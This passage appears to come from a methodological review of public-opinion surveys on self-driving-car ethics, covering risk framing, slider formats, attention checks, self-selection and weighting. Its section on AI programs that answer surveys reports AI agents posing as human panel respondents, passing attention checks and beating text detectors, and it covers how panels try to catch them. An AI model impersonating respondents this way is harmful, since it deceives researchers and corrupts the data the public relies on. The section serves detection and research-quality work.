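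When the 872 participants knew the odds of a collision for both staying in the lane and swerving, their preferences changed considerably with those odds. Nobody wanted the car to swerve when staying was clearly safer, and people still found staying more acceptable when both odds were 50%, according to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a news release from the Society for Risk Analysis. When the bystander's risk was unknown, the odds mattered less and about 70% wanted the car to stay. Meder and colleagues therefore conclude that people regard braking in the lane as a reasonable default. Designers might also like this rule because a car can follow it without estimating anything about the sidewalk.

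The preference for staying is compatible with the American answers about the trolley, because people can favor staying by default when one life is at risk either way and still favor turning to save five. The bystander was also standing on a sidewalk, where people expect to be safe from cars, so the preference for staying here includes a wish not to endanger an uninvolved person. Putting the second person in the next lane would have separated that wish from a preference for staying in the lane.

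In a second experiment, 766 people gave their judgments after the fact. If the car had stayed in its lane, whether it had hit anyone made no difference to their views. If it had swerved, about 40% said that swerving was the right policy when it had hit no one, but fewer than 20% said so when it had hit someone. The car had the same information in both cases, so the outcome should not affect which policy was better. Support for swerving could therefore be half as high in a survey taken after a well-publicized crash as in one taken a month earlier.

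### What one death by automation weighs

*Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) is a study of whether the public counts a death caused by an automated vehicle more heavily than one caused by a human driver. The researchers recruited people near parking facilities in The Hague and Delft in late April and early May 2018, about six weeks after the crash in Tempe. Asking the question directly would probably have produced guesses, so 412 people chose between transport policies for 2045, when about half of traffic would be automated. Each policy listed a yearly number of deaths from conventional cars, from technical failures of automated ones and from deliberate misuse such as hacking, along with a cut in travel time. The researchers included travel time partly to stop people from adding up the deaths and picking the smallest total.

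The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained the choices. For the group who had read the real figures for the Netherlands (about 600 road deaths a year, none from automated vehicles), a policy's score was roughly

−0.009 × (C + 1.54 × T + 2.22 × M) + 0.032 × R,

where C, T and M are the deaths from conventional cars, technical failure and misuse, and R is the percentage cut in travel time. People were more likely to choose a policy with a higher score. One death from a software fault thus counted as much as 1.54 ordinary road deaths, with a margin of error of about 0.23, and one from misuse as much as 2.22.

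This becomes a safety requirement if we suppose that all 600 deaths disappeared and automated vehicles caused some new number instead. For each set of weights, the table gives the number of new deaths that would be as bad as the original 600. These figures are only a rough guide because they go beyond the range of deaths the survey used.

| Weights from | Technical failure | As bad as 600 ordinary deaths | Misuse | As bad as 600 ordinary deaths |
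|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group told of current deaths | 1.54 | 390 | 2.22 | 270 |
| Group told of expert forecasts | 1.12 | 535 | 1.71 | 350 |
| Overakker's earlier Dutch study (2017) | about 4 | 150 | about 5.5 | 110 |

Huang and colleagues say that halving road deaths would already be acceptable to the Dutch. This holds under their own weights for the first group as long as misuse causes no more than about two-thirds of the remaining 300 deaths. It fails badly under Overakker's weights, because 300 deaths from software faults would count as 1,200. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two studies to differences in design and sample. That is plausible, but it would mean that the answer "half" depends on the questionnaire.

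The second group read forecasts, attributed to an expert, of 80 to 170 deaths a year from technical failure and 20 to 80 from misuse. This group then gave technical failures almost no extra weight. The researchers' explanation is that rare deaths stand out, so going from zero deaths to ten seems a bigger change than going from 600 to 610. They expect the extra weight to shrink as automated vehicles cause more deaths, which would mean that people judge each death most harshly when it involves the safest fleets.

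People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the information they read probably caused the difference. News about Tempe may have raised the weights in both groups, but it cannot explain the difference between them. It is less certain that rarity was the reason, because an expert's forecast of 100 deaths also suggests that informed people regard such deaths as normal. The researchers found a clear effect of the forecast numbers themselves only after leaving out the 41% of the second group who said they had not considered the forecast. People who consider forecasts may differ in other ways from those who don't.

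The formula also implies a trade-off between travel time and deaths, which the paper does not discuss at length. A 10% cut in travel time raises a policy's score by 0.32, about as much as preventing 36 ordinary road deaths a year. In the second group, the same cut was worth about 20 deaths prevented a year. Every speed limit above walking pace involves a similar trade-off, though either number would look shocking in a newspaper.

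### What the car should take into account

People give a different impression when asked directly about travel time. For *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (2025), Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues at Utrecht University and the Dutch research organization TNO asked 100 people to rate how relevant various considerations were to a car's decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Some scenarios were critical, with lives at stake, and others were ordinary driving.

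| Consideration | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status of those at risk | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The first four differed significantly between the two kinds of scene. Obeying the law and avoiding minor vehicle damage matter more when nobody is likely to die. This is unsurprising, but it is a reason against applying weights from crash dilemmas to ordinary driving.

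Arrival time scored low in both columns, and participants generally argued that safety should always come first. Yet the people in The Hague and Delft gave up safety for speed when they had to choose between whole packages. The samples differ, but the difference between the tasks is probably more important. A person rating relevance can call safety supremely relevant and time nearly irrelevant without saying how many minutes they would give up for a given gain in safety, and a car's software needs that rate.

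Gros and colleagues were testing a method for finding out which considerations belong on the list, and they do not present the scores as instructions. Their participants, all under 35 and recruited on campus, suggested adding damage to surroundings and energy use. Experts who discussed everyday scenes for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) pointed out that risk changes while the car waits. Staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first but become less safe the longer it waits. None of these lay surveys could capture that change, because a single picture or a yearly total does not show it.

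### Small probabilities and how people read them

Surveys about risk cover situations that occur in real driving and trade-offs that engineers have to make. But they require respondents to understand probabilities, which the Moral Machine's unrealistic scenarios did not. The best evidence on how well people understand probabilities comes from medicine.

*Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, lists common errors in judging risk. People attend to the first number in "10 out of 100" and neglect the second, so it can feel different from "1 out of 10". They also judge a risk by how frightening it is. Patients whose fracture risk is at least 20% often regard it as low or intermediate. If the Americans in Krügel and Uhl's study felt the same about a 20% risk to five people on a track, the finding that 49% would divert the trolley reflects how large they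 thought that risk was as well as their moral views.

The near-identical answers to the trolley and the road workers are ambiguous for the same reason. A risk of 0.2% against 1% has the same ratio as 20% against 100%. Participants may have understood that only the ratio affects which option leads to fewer expected deaths, or they may have compared the two numbers and paid little attention to how small both were. Which of these they did makes no difference to choosing a side, but it would matter for deciding how much to slow down, which depends on the absolute size of the risk.

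Describing risks in words is no more reliable than using numbers. *Words and numbers* calls terms such as "likely" and "rare" "elastic", and people interpret them differently in different contexts. The German survey's "very small, but not zero" could mean one in a thousand to one respondent and one in a billion to another. The red bars showed only the relative sizes of the risks, so we cannot determine from the survey how many extra collisions people would accept to prevent one death.

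Stating risks as frequencies helps in some cases. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that physicians who made frequent errors with conditional probabilities did much better when they saw the same information as counts of people. Researchers could likewise tell respondents in a driving survey that out of ten million cars passing at this distance, three will hit the cyclist. Graphics help less reliably. *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* reports that workshop participants preferred bar and pie charts and often found arrays of icons confusing. People do not necessarily understand their preferred format best, so a researcher who uses red bars should also show some respondents plain numbers and compare the answers.

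Better displays will not solve the problem for everyone. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70 with varying levels of health literacy* compared several well-designed ways of showing survival rates and side effects, and found no difference in how well the women understood them. Women with low health literacy understood the survival rates less well in every format. A survey about traffic risk can screen such people out with control questions, as the German one did, but it then leaves out people who face the same risks on the road as everyone else.

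## Effects of the web format, task difficulty and digital literacy

Someone who understands the risks in a question still has to enter an answer on a web page. People differ in how much effort they are willing to make and in digital literacy, which is skill and ease in using computers and web pages. If a page is hard to use, the answers depend partly on how well people cope with it. This measurement problem would remain even if the respondents were a perfect sample of the public.

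### Feedback on the Wuppertal survey

To check for this problem in their own survey of misclassifications, Chan and colleagues asked participants at the end how complicated they had found it, from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated). The 412 ratings averaged 3.04, where 3 meant "challenging", with a standard deviation of 0.88. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten were "complicated" or "extremely complicated". The average may understate the difficulty, because 108 of the 520 participants gave no rating, including anyone who gave up halfway.

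Respondents could also leave comments. One had trouble deciding which slider to move so that the ratings fitted together. Another found the criteria very complicated for a non-specialist and would have preferred school grades or a scale from 1 to 10. A third struggled to empathize with an AI and did not know what it learns from moving objects. The paper quotes ten comments but does not say how many people made similar ones, so it is unclear how common each problem was.

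Some of the difficulty was intentional. The researchers showed people the actual cost values, without translating them into simpler terms, partly to find out whether the task requires technical understanding, and the comments suggest that it does.

The paper explains the comments with cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a little information in mind at once. The task creates some of the load, since respondents have to imagine what a car would do after each of five mistakes. The layout adds more, through sliders and unfamiliar units. Someone working out the scale has less attention left for the moral question and may take a short cut. According to a theory that Metzler (2018) applies to web surveys, people are more likely to take short cuts when a task is harder or when they are less motivated. In the Wuppertal survey, a short cut could mean giving every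 mistake the same rating or moving the sliders more or less at random.

Such answers don't cancel out in a large sample. Rating all mistakes alike pulls the average toward the equal-cost rule, and random ratings tend to do the same. Suppose that careful respondents rate an overlooked human 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a gap of two slider positions, and that a fifth of all respondents take one of these shortcuts. The average gap shrinks to 1.6 positions, which makes the combined ratio about 40. The threshold for treating a patch as human then rises from 1% to about 2.5%, so the car takes more risks with people even though no respondent asked for that.

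Two people commented that they learned during the survey. One understood some questions only after answering the same question several times, and the other gradually got a sense of what to rate higher or lower. People answered just under ten questions on average, so if the first two served as practice, about a fifth of the answers came from people still learning. Chan and colleagues mention a possible training effect but treat it as an assumption. A comparison of everyone's first answers with their later ones, like the one Awad and colleagues made for the Moral Machine, would test it.

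The people who answered from outside the car had a harder task, because they had to picture each scene from a viewpoint other than the camera's before judging it. The two groups therefore differed in effort as well as viewpoint, which confounds the comparison between them. Some people may also have forgotten the instruction and answered as passengers, which would make the survey understate the effect of perspective. The paper recommends giving each group pictures from its own viewpoint.

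### Digital literacy as an untested explanation

Chan and colleagues recorded each person's gender, age, education, field of work, driver's license and usual means of transport. They did not measure digital literacy, prior knowledge of AI or mental load. They expect that people with less digital literacy found the page more distracting, but they base this on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory in which people's attitude to a technology depends on how easy and how useful they think it is. The researchers reason that people who found the survey hard to use probably put less effort into it.

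The researchers add that women tend to report more anxiety about computers and less confidence with them than men do, so the interface could have affected women's answers more. That could cast doubt on the clearest difference in the survey, the one between women and men, but trouble with a slider would not obviously produce that difference. Random answers pull an average toward the middle of the scale, while women's average for mistaking a human for a driveable surface was 5.65 out of 6. The interface could explain this only if people who struggled with it tended to push the slider to the high end. The researchers asked about both gender and difficulty, so they could check whether women who found the survey easy gave lower ratings than women who found it hard, but the paper gives only the overall average for difficulty.

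Future surveys could measure digital literacy directly. Age is a poor substitute because older adults' internet skills vary considerably, as Hargittai, Piper and Morris (2019) point out in *From internet access to internet skills*. Self-ratings have problems too. *ICT skills measurement in social surveys* finds discrepancies between Polish adults' self-ratings and their results on a direct test, perhaps because people in more skilled groups feel that others expect them to be skilled. Tung and Wenz (2025), in *Scenario-Based Measures of Smartphone Skills in Online Surveys*, are studying an alternative that assesses how well people perform in realistic scenarios. However, any test inside a web survey still misses people who were unable to reach it.

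### Sliders, buttons and typed numbers

There is better evidence on sliders, though the most relevant experiment dates from December 2001. In *Sliders for the Smart*, Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011) had 779 people rate two health products on a seven-point scale, the same number of points as in Wuppertal. About half, chosen at random, used sliders, and the others clicked on buttons. Of the 391 people with sliders, 20 quit during the experiment, compared with 3 of the 388 with buttons. Those who finished took an average of 35 seconds with sliders and 16 with buttons, though the Java program behind the sliders may have loaded slowly.

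The numbers are too small to establish the researchers' conclusion, reflected in the title, that sliders are a problem especially for people with less education. Among the less educated, 10 of 220 people quit with sliders and 2 of 231 with buttons. Among the better educated, 4 of 165 quit with sliders and 1 of 156 with buttons. The difference among the better educated points the same way. It is not statistically significant, but with only five people quitting it could hardly have been.

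People also chose the middle less often with sliders than with buttons. For one product, 10.5% gave a middle rating with sliders and 15.8% with buttons, and for the other, 11.6% and 21.0%. This is surprising because the slider's handle started in the middle, and the program counted an untouched handle as a middle answer. Perhaps people thought they had to move it. In the Moral Machine's closing questionnaire, the middle of the sliders meant equal treatment. If users were similarly reluctant to choose it, the results understate how many wanted the car to treat people alike.

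Modern browsers can show a slider without Java, so fewer people would probably quit today. Newer evidence is also more favorable to sliders. In *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*, a study for the polling company YouGov, Simas (2024) randomly assigned people to answer 15 questions on a scale from 0 to 100 using either sliders or text boxes. People with sliders gave higher answers to almost every question. People who typed preferred round numbers and used about eight different numbers across the 15 questions, compared with eleven for people with sliders. Typed answers were significantly less accurate on six of the nine questions that had a correct answer.

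Sliders do not always raise the average answer, however. *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* reports lower averages and more missing answers with slider bars than with buttons. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the format by subtracting a fixed amount.

If a slider raised every rating equally, the ratios between confusion costs would stay the same except at the top of the scale. Someone who already rates an overlooked human as "fatal" could raise only their ratings for false alarms, which would make the car less cautious.

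### Phones and interviewers

Many people now answer surveys on a phone, where the screen is small and other things compete for attention. *Effects of Mobile versus PC Web on Survey Response Quality* describes an experiment that invited 1,390 panel members to complete the same questionnaire on both a smartphone and a computer. The researchers expected worse answers on the phone. Quirk's, a market research magazine, reports that a test of this kind, which randomized the order of the devices, found no difference in data quality. This result is reassuring for ordinary questionnaires but less so for the Wuppertal survey, where respondents had to judge a marked object in a wide street photograph and a distant pedestrian may be hard to make out on a phone.

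An interviewer can help people who struggle with a web page. In *Understanding the use of CATI and web-based data collection methods*, Kini, Cawi and colleagues (2024) studied 2,089 patients of American community health centers who answered health questionnaires on the web, by telephone or both. On one questionnaire, 43% of web respondents skipped at least one question, compared with 22% of telephone respondents. They also classified patients as digitally ready or not, based on whether the patients had a device and internet access at home and how comfortable they were with technology. At one center, patients who were not digitally ready needed help with 62% of the questionnaires they completed on the web, compared with 26% for those who were ready.

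These patients chose between web and telephone themselves, so the two methods may have attracted different people. *Comparison of response patterns in different survey designs* compares panel members who could answer only online with others who could choose how to answer. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, but among the people with a choice, those who picked different methods differed substantially. This pattern would be expected if the method has little effect on the answers but different people prefer different methods.

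Kini and colleagues also mention that staff at the center spent more time clearing up confusion about the questions than helping with the technology. Some of what looks like low digital literacy may therefore be difficulty understanding the questions, which a better slider would not fix. An interviewer's explanation might help. However, *Feasibility properties of the EQ-5D-3L and 5L in the general population*, which found more missing answers among older people, warns that people may give an interviewer more socially acceptable answers. In a crash survey, they might be less willing to tell an interviewer that the car should kill an old man.

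### Attention checks

Researchers often include attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them should get right, and exclude participants who fail them. Bigman and Gray did this in all three of their studies and announced the exclusions in advance.

| Study | Attention checks | Recruited | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yesterday and breakfast, slider puzzle, recall of the survey | 3,003 | 647 (22%) |
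| 2 | yesterday and breakfast, recall of the survey | 1,004 | 157 (16%) |
| 3 | yesterday and breakfast | 1,009 | 16 (2%) |

Everyone had to say what day yesterday was and what they had eaten for breakfast. In the slider puzzle, people had to set slider X to 15, Y to a higher number divisible by 10, and Z to a number higher than Y. For the recall check, they had to say whether the survey had been about a self-driving car or a human driver, and whether it had offered an option to treat people equally.

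Excluding people who fail the puzzle can improve the data. Suppose 80% of respondents read the question and 90% of those choose equal treatment, while the other 20% click on one of three options at random. The survey then shows 79% for equal treatment, and excluding the random clickers raises this to 90%, the correct figure for people who gave a real answer. But suppose the 20% did read the question, failed only because the puzzle was difficult, and favor equal treatment 60% of the time. The correct figure is then 84%, and excluding them makes the result six points too high.

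A slider puzzle is a risky check because it partly tests whether people can use a slider, and Bigman and Gray's version also requires arithmetic. Simas included a check that told people to leave one question unanswered, and 90% passed with text boxes but only 60% with sliders. Counting everyone who had set the slider to zero as correct raised the slider pass rate to 78%. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the questions, so rushing does not explain the difference.

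If older people fail such checks more often, excluding those who fail shrinks a group that was already too small. In the American half of study 1, Bigman and Gray had recruited 328 people in the oldest age group, when a representative sample needed 467. They do not say in their reporting summary how many people of each age failed. Even so, recruitment may have skewed the sample more than the checks did. If 30% of the oldest group and 19% of everyone else failed, for example, the oldest group's share of the sample would have fallen from 22% to between 19% and 20%, compared with a target of 31%.

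The recall check raises a different concern because participants had to recall the feature that differed between the two experimental groups. After the exclusions, 1,129 people remained in the forced-choice group and 1,223 in the group with the equality option. If both groups started with about 1,500, the checks removed more people from the forced-choice group, which could make the two less comparable. This cannot overturn the main result, however, because even if all of the 280 or so people excluded from the equality group had rejected equal treatment, about 80% of the group would still have chosen it for gender and more than 60% for age.

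### AI programs that answer surveys

A failed attention check also does not prove that a computer program answered the survey. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* criticizes a study for assuming it does, because people fail at similar rates. AI agents, programs that can operate a web page on their own, can now pass many of the usual checks.

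In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues distinguish several ways AI can affect a survey. People may ask a chatbot to help with their answers, they may give an agent the survey link and let it answer, or an agent may run its own account on a survey panel (a pool of registered participants) with no human involved. Rothschild and colleagues argue that research has shown agents can complete a single survey, but not that they can take part repeatedly and on a large scale without being noticed. One of the researchers works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it.

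Estimates of how common AI agents are among survey respondents vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Fewer than 1% of responses in 12 of the samples looked AI-generated, compared with about 16% in the other, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, writes that Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the only exception to the low rates. Prolific paid for the study and created the detection tool, so it has an interest in the result. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with only 2.4% of people tested in person. Hurried people at home may fail more often, but false alarms would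 have to be very common to explain a rate of 41%.

If agents submit 1% of responses, they can change a survey percentage by at most one point, but at 16% or 41% they could change which answer is most common. They cannot have affected the Moral Machine, the Wuppertal survey or Bigman and Gray's studies, which collected their data before such agents existed. New surveys that repeat the old questions are at greater risk, because language models may have learned the Moral Machine's published results during training. If agents reproduced those results, a repeat of the survey would make public opinion wrongly appear unchanged.

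Survey panels try to keep AI agents out through rules and monitoring. Prolific and Mechanical Turk forbid the use of AI, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Rothschild and colleagues add that the better panels track each participant's history and device and look for unusual patterns across surveys. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that the panel company CloudResearch has detected fully autonomous agents trying to take surveys on its platforms. In February 2026, Prolific introduced a check for automated environments that identified all five agents in the company's own test.

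A perfect score against five known agents does not guarantee success against the next one. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing text detectors easily recognize simple uses of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person. Combining several traces the agents left in their behavior worked considerably better than the text detectors. This is useful for crash surveys, where people mostly click and move sliders and write hardly any text.

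Checks for agents can also exclude real people. An earlier Prolific check wrongly flagged 0.6% of humans. If 1% of respondents are agents and a check with that error rate catches all of them, more than a third of the respondents it flags are human. If people who use a computer in unusual ways are more likely to be flagged, excluding them skews the sample as a difficult attention check does.

### Remedies

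Interviewing a few people while they try out a survey takes little effort and helps find problems. Ali and colleagues found in ten such interviews that nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse one medical error was than another. The Wuppertal team received its comments along with the data, too late to change the page without making earlier and later answers hard to compare.

The case for practice questions is weaker, since it rests mainly on the two comments about learning during the survey. Examples can also steer people. If a practice question shows an overlooked pedestrian with the slider at "fatal", many respondents will probably copy that rating. Researchers could give practice questions without model answers to a random half of the participants and see whether the two halves' ratings differ.

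Chan and colleagues propose showing respondents a map of the pedestrians the car would overlook, but they have not tested this. The map should show the car's needless stops as well, because seeing only the overlooked pedestrians would encourage everyone to ask for maximum caution. The map would also give respondents more to take in, and many already found the survey difficult.

Simpler scales have the best experimental support, at least for replacing sliders with buttons. Seven buttons could offer the same values as the Wuppertal sliders without any dragging, but the units would still be unfamiliar. The scale from 1 to 10 that one respondent asked for would be more familiar and easier to use, but the researchers would then have to decide how many times worse a 9 is than a 5, and so make part of the moral judgment themselves.

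## Self-selection, age and gender in the samples

Most surveys about automated vehicles depend on self-selection, meaning people choose whether to take part. If the people who take part think differently from the rest, the results can misrepresent the public even when they describe the participants accurately. Researchers can count how many women or older people answered and correct for a shortage, but they usually know nothing about the people who saw a link to a survey about self-driving cars and didn't click on it.

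### Who took part

The Moral Machine's 2.3 million users found the website and decided to play. Rahwan (2018) calls the sample self-selected in *Reporting Summary*, a methods form that the journal requires, and gives demographic information for about 586,000 users. This is only a quarter of the total, because the questionnaire was optional and the team added it four months after the launch. Of the users with demographic information, 27% were women. If the population is half women, a man was about 2.6 times as likely as a woman to end up in this group.

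Awad and colleagues report that most Moral Machine users were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) compared the youngest quarter of users, aged 18 to 21, with the oldest quarter, aged 32 and over. Because the older group includes people in their early thirties, this comparison provides little evidence about people of 70.

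Users opted out of having their answers used in only about 44,000 of 2.86 million completed sessions, or 1.5%. The selection that matters was in who came to the site.

People on an open website can also choose how often to answer. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 answers sacrificed four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of answers sacrificed the people. The paper treats the odd result as noise, but chance would not produce so large a difference in 649 answers. One person or program answering repeatedly, or a fault in recording the answers, seems more likely. Such cases hardly affect averages over millions of answers, but they could badly mislead anyone who looks up a single dilemma.

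The Wuppertal survey of misclassifications had 520 participants and a much better balance of genders, with women giving 48% of the answers and men 50%. But its participants were volunteers too. The researchers suspected that these volunteers were unusually interested in the subject, and cited a study in which older people had less interest and less confidence in automated driving than younger people. They also noted that the participants came from a limited region.

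People on paid panels answer surveys for money and may have no interest in cars, which reduces one source of bias, but they still chose to register and are comfortable online. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list, such as one of addresses, so that everyone on it has a known chance of being invited. Some self-selection remains when people decline the invitation.

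### Why size does not cure selection

It is tempting to think that 2.3 million people must be enough to make up for a skewed sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why they may not be. The difference between a survey's average and the true average of the population is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and the answer a person would give. The share of the population that takes part is f, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which measures how much people disagree. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero because only chance decides who is in it, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to take part.

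Suppose the population is three billion internet users who are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, so σ is 0.5. With 2.3 million participants, f is about 0.00077 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 36. If we assume a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 36 × 0.5 = 0.09. About 59% of participants would answer yes, when the correct figure for the population is 50%. The usual formula for random samples would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

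The same identity tells us how large a random sample would have to be to do equally well:

equivalent random sample = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

In this example, the equivalent sample is about 31 people. Collecting more answers in the same way would help very little, since doubling the number of participants to 4.6 million would raise the equivalent sample only to about 61.

The figure of 31 depends on the assumed correlation of 0.005, which is larger than it sounds. At that correlation, about nine in 10,000 people who would say yes take part, compared with about six in 10,000 of those who would say no, so the first group is 44% more likely to participate. Meng estimated a correlation of this size (with a negative sign) for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 American election. He calculated that answers from 1% of eligible voters, also about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate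 as a random sample of 400. Because that survey would cover a larger share of its population, a 10% difference in willingness to take part would produce the same correlation. If the difference were also only 10% for the Moral Machine, its results would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people instead of 31.

Nobody can calculate the real correlation between taking part and moral judgment from the Moral Machine's data, because everyone in the data took part. The calculation would require another source for the whole population's judgments, and there is no official count of them.

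Some results could withstand even the larger error of nine points. Users spared the younger group about three times in four, so a clear majority would remain. But they let the car stay on course only about 53% of the time, and an error of that size could easily reverse this result.

### A large survey with a known answer

Vaccination surveys can be checked against official figures because health authorities count the doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three American surveys with the official share of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

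| Survey | How it found people | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon and Facebook | invitations to Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Bureau's Household Pulse | texts and emails to sampled households | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | panel recruited by mail from an address list | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

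The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey had a margin of error too small to see on a graph, but its estimates were far from the truth. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

The Facebook survey reached about one American adult in a thousand each week, a similar share to the Moral Machine's in the example, and its 17-point error implies a correlation of roughly 0.01. This suggests that the correlation of 0.005 assumed for the Moral Machine is not especially pessimistic. However, people who answer health surveys may well be more likely to support vaccination, and it is less obvious why people who enjoy a game about car crashes would be more likely to prefer sparing women.

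The Facebook survey was even less accurate in India. *Exploring the big data paradox* reports that it received a median of 25,000 responses a week there, which gave estimates only as accurate as those from a random sample of two people.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also found that a smaller Indian poll with a conventional design was only as accurate as a random sample of nine people, so careful design doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

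The Facebook survey's designers objected that it was never meant to estimate a national average. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, point out that Meng's identity applies to averages, and that a survey can measure trends and rankings correctly even if every level it estimates is wrong. By early May 2021, their survey ranked the American states by vaccination rate fairly accurately, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Matching that accuracy by summer would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people.

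This defense extends to the Moral Machine's comparisons between countries only if self-selection distorts the answers in roughly the same way everywhere, which is doubtful. The website was available in ten languages, including German but not Indonesian. Most Indonesians needed a foreign language to use it, so those who did were probably a more unusual group within their country than the German users were. Reinhart and Tibshirani's ranking also became accurate only once the states' vaccination rates had moved apart, whereas many of the differences between countries in the Moral Machine are small.

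### What weighting can repair

Weighting makes up for a shortage of some group by counting its members' answers more heavily. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men hold a view. In a sample with 27% women and 73% men, the overall figure is 0.27 × 60 + 0.73 × 50 = 52.7%. If each woman's answer counts 1.85 times and each man's 0.68 times, the two groups have equal weight and the figure rises to 55%, which corrects an error of 2.3 points.

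Awad and colleagues discuss this correction for gender and carried out a more thorough one for American users who filled in the questionnaire. They divided these users into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and weighted the cells to match census data. Twenty cells had no users, but these covered less than 4% of the population. After weighting, the five strongest preferences kept their order and changed little in size. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably.

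This is good evidence that the shortage of women and older people did not produce the main American results. But it depends on what Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption, that the users in each cell think like the people in that cell who never visited the site.

Weighting a sample by gender may not correct for self-selection by people interested in technology. Suppose enthusiasts make up 10% of the population but 60% of a sample, and that 70% of enthusiasts and 40% of everyone else hold some view. Then 43% of the population holds the view, but the sample gives 58%. If enthusiasts are equally common among the men and women in the sample, weighting by gender leaves this error unchanged. Researchers could correct it only if they had asked about enthusiasm and knew how common enthusiasts were in the population.

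The vaccination surveys had a similar problem. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people with at most a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, so its sample matched the population on both, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the small Axios-Ipsos poll mainly to how it recruited people, since its weights made little difference.

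Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people without internet access if a survey includes none of them. Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to the roughly 5% of its panel members who have no access at home, but they typically made up only 1% of respondents in 2021. The error from leaving offline people out depends on how many there are and how much their views differ from everyone else's. If they differ by 20 points, leaving them out shifts the result by one point when they are 5% of the population and by ten points when they are half of it.

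Researchers running a worldwide survey also have to decide how much weight to give each country. The number of Moral Machine users per country in the analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125, with the largest group making up nearly a fifth of all users. Weighting countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting them by population would give great influence to the Indians who happened to visit the site. Awad and colleagues consider each choice defensible and open to criticism.

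They treat their users as a sample of a "population of interest", people who know technology well and are likely to adopt automated vehicles early. They add that the sample is less biased than those in much of psychology and behavioral economics. That may be true, but choosing a different population of interest mostly redefines the problem. They concede that it is hard to verify that this population is 28% female, the figure they use for their sample. Many of the people an automated vehicle might hit will also never buy one.

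### Differences in judgment and differences in participation

Age and gender bias a survey's overall result only if the groups judge differently and are over- or underrepresented in the sample. With two groups, the error is the difference between their answers multiplied by the error in one group's share of the sample. Women's share of respondents to the Moral Machine questionnaire was 23 percentage points too low, so a ten-point gap between women's and men's answers would shift the overall result by 2.3 points. A ten-point shift would require a gap of more than 43 points.

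Differences in judgment between the Moral Machine's users were mostly modest. Kim and colleagues compared users by age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and culture, and every group leaned the same way on all nine preferences. Conservatives and progressives answered much alike, while age and gender made the most difference. Both men and women tended to spare women, for example, but the tendency was stronger among women.

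The difference can matter more when a survey asks for a number. In the Wuppertal survey, women rated overlooking a person on the road about eleven times as serious as men did. Averaging the exponents gives a combined rating of about 133,000 if women and men are equally represented, and about 76,000 if 27% of respondents are women, as in the Moral Machine. The effect on the car's behavior would be smaller if ratings for false alarms fell as well.

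Self-selection can also create or exaggerate a difference between groups. Women who volunteer for a survey about AI may be less typical of women than male volunteers are of men, and comparing the two would then reveal little about women and men in general. Female users of the Moral Machine were also more likely to be young than male users, so an apparent effect of gender could really be an effect of age. Awad and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects of six personal characteristics together. This separates the effect of gender from that of age among the users, but it does not correct for self-selection.

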